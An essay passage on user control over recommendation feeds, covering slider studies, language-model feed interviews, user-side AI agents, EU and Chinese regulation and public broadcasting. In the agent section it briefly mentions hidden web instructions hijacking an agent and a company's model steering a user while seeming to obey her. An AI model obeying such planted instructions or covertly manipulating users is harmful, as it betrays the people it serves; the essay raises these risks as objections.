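In *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, Fabbri (2026) tested a slider on a purpose-built site for short videos. The slider ran from 0 (pure exploration) to 1 (only a person's preferred topics). At 0.8, of six personalized videos, the software picked five from preferred topics and one from elsewhere. People could also adjust the weight of individual topics, rate videos, and set how many recommendations came from a simple popularity ranking.

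In the first study, 33 people each received 100 recommendations, and 27 of them said they were willing to use the controls. They used them actively at first and slightly less over time. Prompts in the middle of the session raised use for two rounds, then it gradually fell. The like and dislike buttons were the most popular control. The topic sliders came second, but they were also the control most often named as least favourite.

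A second study tested a revised site with 20 people. The site had another slider, which divided the exploratory videos between topics like those a person had seen and topics they had never seen. Eighty percent of participants agreed that the sliders let them diversify what they watched, but 55% didn't agree that the controls helped them avoid unwanted videos, and 60% didn't agree that the controls led to more of the videos they preferred. The ten people whom a researcher guided were more positive than the ten who worked alone, which may have been because they understood the controls better or because they were being polite.

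These studies involved small groups of volunteers who had agreed to try the controls, so they can't show how many people would find the controls unprompted. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents …*, note that typically only a small minority of users adopt the controls that platforms offer. If 5% of listeners move a slider, the company still decides how much novelty the other 95% receive, so the default setting matters at least as much as the slider.

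In 2025, TikTok introduced a "Manage Topics" page with sliders for more than ten subjects. It resembles Fabbri's topic controls, but the sliders let people adjust how much they see of each named subject, not ask for the unfamiliar. The social network Bluesky goes further and lets people replace the ranking itself. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can choose among tens of thousands of custom feeds there, some with tens of thousands of users.

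### Saying what one wants

Language models let people describe the feed they want instead of adjusting sliders. *Bonsai* (2025) presents a tool that builds a social media feed from such a description. *PILOT* (2025) describes a more cautious design, in which a language model turns a request into filters and other rules but adds them only after the user accepts them. This lets users see how the model interpreted their request and correct any misunderstanding. In the study, the model never ranked the posts itself.

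But she may not know what to write, a problem Popowski and colleagues call the articulation gap. Someone who asks for funny posts may not have considered how much sarcasm they can stand, and a researcher who wants to follow new work may not have decided how much should come from other fields.

In one experiment, 400 participants first described the Bluesky feed they wanted. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, its topics, and what makes a post useful or unwelcome. The others received similar instructions but revised their descriptions alone. After the interview, 48% preferred the new feed to their original one, 29% preferred the original and 23% were neutral. Among people who revised alone, preferences split almost evenly. The interview questions seem to have helped more than a second attempt alone.

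This study measured people's first reactions, so it doesn't show whether they kept using the feeds. The interview could also influence what they asked for, because the model suggested directions and gave examples. A company's own model could steer Mara during such an interview while appearing to take her instructions.

### An agent on the listener's side

Lazar and his co-authors propose that a language-model agent should work for the person instead of the platform. The agent would keep a record of what she had recently seen and a description of her preferences in ordinary language, which she could read and correct. It would search many sites for candidates and choose among them. Because it could work out what an item was like from the text of an article or the description of a song, it wouldn't need to infer this by tracking millions of people. Mara could ask why it had picked something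 and tell it to stop.

Such an agent could give her a kind of explanation Brown wants from recommenders, and it would reduce the platform's power over her. If she ran it on her own device and could replace it, it would come close to what Pettit's view requires. If another company ran it and could change its instructions overnight, that company would have power over her instead. Lazar and colleagues recognize this danger, since an agent that handled most of a person's digital life could give its maker finer control than any platform has now.

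They consider other objections too. Web pages can contain hidden instructions that hijack an agent, and a hijacked agent would have a detailed model of its user. Supervising an agent may also be tiring. An agent that obeyed its user perfectly might narrow her interests, though the authors reply that she could tell it to seek variety. People who send agents to fetch things may also see less of each other's tastes, so Mara might miss the friend who would have lent her the record.

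Platforms have little reason to cooperate with such agents. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, calls them "Attention Guardians" and expects the major platforms to restrict them from browsing their sites. He sees more promise in social networks built on open protocols, where no single company controls access.

### Choosing a surprise without choosing what it is

With all these controls, Mara can choose how much surprise she receives but not what it will be. If she could name the record, she would be searching for it. An interview can help her put unspoken wishes into words, but she had no wish for Malian guitar before she heard any.

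Whoever picks the unfamiliar songs still has power over a listener after she sets how much novelty she wants. Suppose she asks for 20% novelty and hears 50 songs a week. The service could take all ten unfamiliar songs from a label it owns and still follow her setting.

Mara can reduce this power and still be surprised by choosing who recommends songs to her. She might take three songs a week from a friend, three from a radio presenter and four from software, then drop whichever source disappoints her. No single source would control all her discoveries. Bluesky's custom feeds already work somewhat like this. She could also rule some things out in advance, decide when surprises may arrive, and check a list of where they came from. If the list showed ten songs from one label, she could ask the company why.

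### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people some control over recommender systems. Under Article 27, an online platform must explain in plain language the main parameters of its recommender, why they matter, and what options people have for changing them. If it offers several options, people must be able to switch between them easily at any time. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. The Act defines online platforms as services that store and publish material for their users, so a service that plays only music it has licensed may fall outside both articles.

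Fabbri describes how a Dutch organisation, Bits of Freedom, made the right to an unprofiled feed more useful. It sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned people to a profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choices in place, since having to choose repeatedly wears people down and infringes their autonomy. Meta changed its apps in January 2026. In March an appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Dutch users can now rely on a court to stop Meta from overriding their choice, which is the kind of check that Pettit's view calls for.

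The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the Union's privacy regulators, adopted guidance on the same option in September 2026. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards profiling. While someone is using the unprofiled feed, the platform shouldn't keep collecting data to profile them.

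None of these duties requires novelty. European regulators came closer to requiring it in a case against TikTok. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, that the feed appeared to break the Act by repeatedly recommending similar videos, which can be harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission relied on Articles 34 and 35, which oblige very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks. Even if the preliminary finding becomes final, it would require TikTok to reduce a harm but not to recommend anything unfamiliar.

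### China's rules and public broadcasters

China's government has asked for variety more directly. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, let people turn off personalized recommendations and delete the tags a service uses to describe them. They also require companies to promote mainstream values. In November 2024 regulators began a campaign against "information cocoons", a term Sunstein had used for feeds and communities in which people meet only what they already like. The regulators told platforms to make recommendations more varied and to stop pushing very similar content.

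More rules may follow for children. In September 2026 China's internet regulator released a draft regulation on minors. China Daily's *Draft regulation aims to shield minors online* (2026) presents it as part of a wider effort to protect them online. Caixin's *未成年人用网拟定新规* (2026), published the same month, describes proposals to limit algorithms that lure minors into heavy use and to ban offering them virtual companions.

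Some of these measures resemble European ones, but the Chinese state also decides what a varied feed may contain. *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (Cowhig, 2026) translates an article by Zhuang Rongwen, a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. Zhuang reports that between 2021 and 2025 campaigns removed 828 million items of "illegal and undesirable information" and acted against 170 million accounts. A person in China could have a feed full of unfamiliar subjects and still never meet an idea the authorities had removed.

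Public broadcasters also promote the unfamiliar on the state's behalf, but they offer it themselves. Under its Royal Charter, which runs until the end of 2027, the BBC should encourage people to explore new subjects. A public music service with that aim could play Mara a Malian record and tell her why. She would know that broadening tastes was part of its job, and she could listen to something else. This depends on editors being independent, because a government that controls funding or appointments can influence what they choose.

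### How far a state should go

Gingerich takes seriously the principle that adults should choose for themselves when to be educated or transformed, and by whom. A state that picked the unfamiliar songs would take that choice away from Mara just as a company does. The state would also be harder to escape, since canceling a subscription is easier than leaving a country.

However, if the state does nothing, the companies keep the power they have. Pettit thinks law can protect people from private power without dominating them, provided they share control over the law and can contest it. The Dutch case meets this condition fairly well, because an independent organisation brought the complaint and Meta could appeal. European enforcement is less open elsewhere. Fabbri points out that the Commission keeps most documents about enforcing the Act confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge why it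 pursues one platform and not another.

A law could also require novelty without naming particular works. Since the 1990s, France has made radio stations play a quota of French-language songs, part of which must be new releases or music by new talent. A similar law might require Mara's service to include one song in 20 from outside her usual tastes unless she declined. The government wouldn't choose the songs, but somebody would have to define "outside her usual tastes", and that definition would determine which musicians gained listeners. The same power would be far more dangerous if applied to politics or religion, because a government could classify its critics' views as familiar and its supporters' views as novel.

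The safest measures are those that would do little damage if a worse government inherited them. Such a government would find it easy to turn a single official channel of discoveries into propaganda, but hard to do the same with a right to see the rule behind a feed, turn profiling off and have it stay off. If a state wants people to meet more of the unfamiliar, it would do better to fund several libraries, broadcasters and groups of critics that can disagree with it and with one another. Each could keep a fixed shelf like the one described earlier, and Mara could choose which ones to browse.
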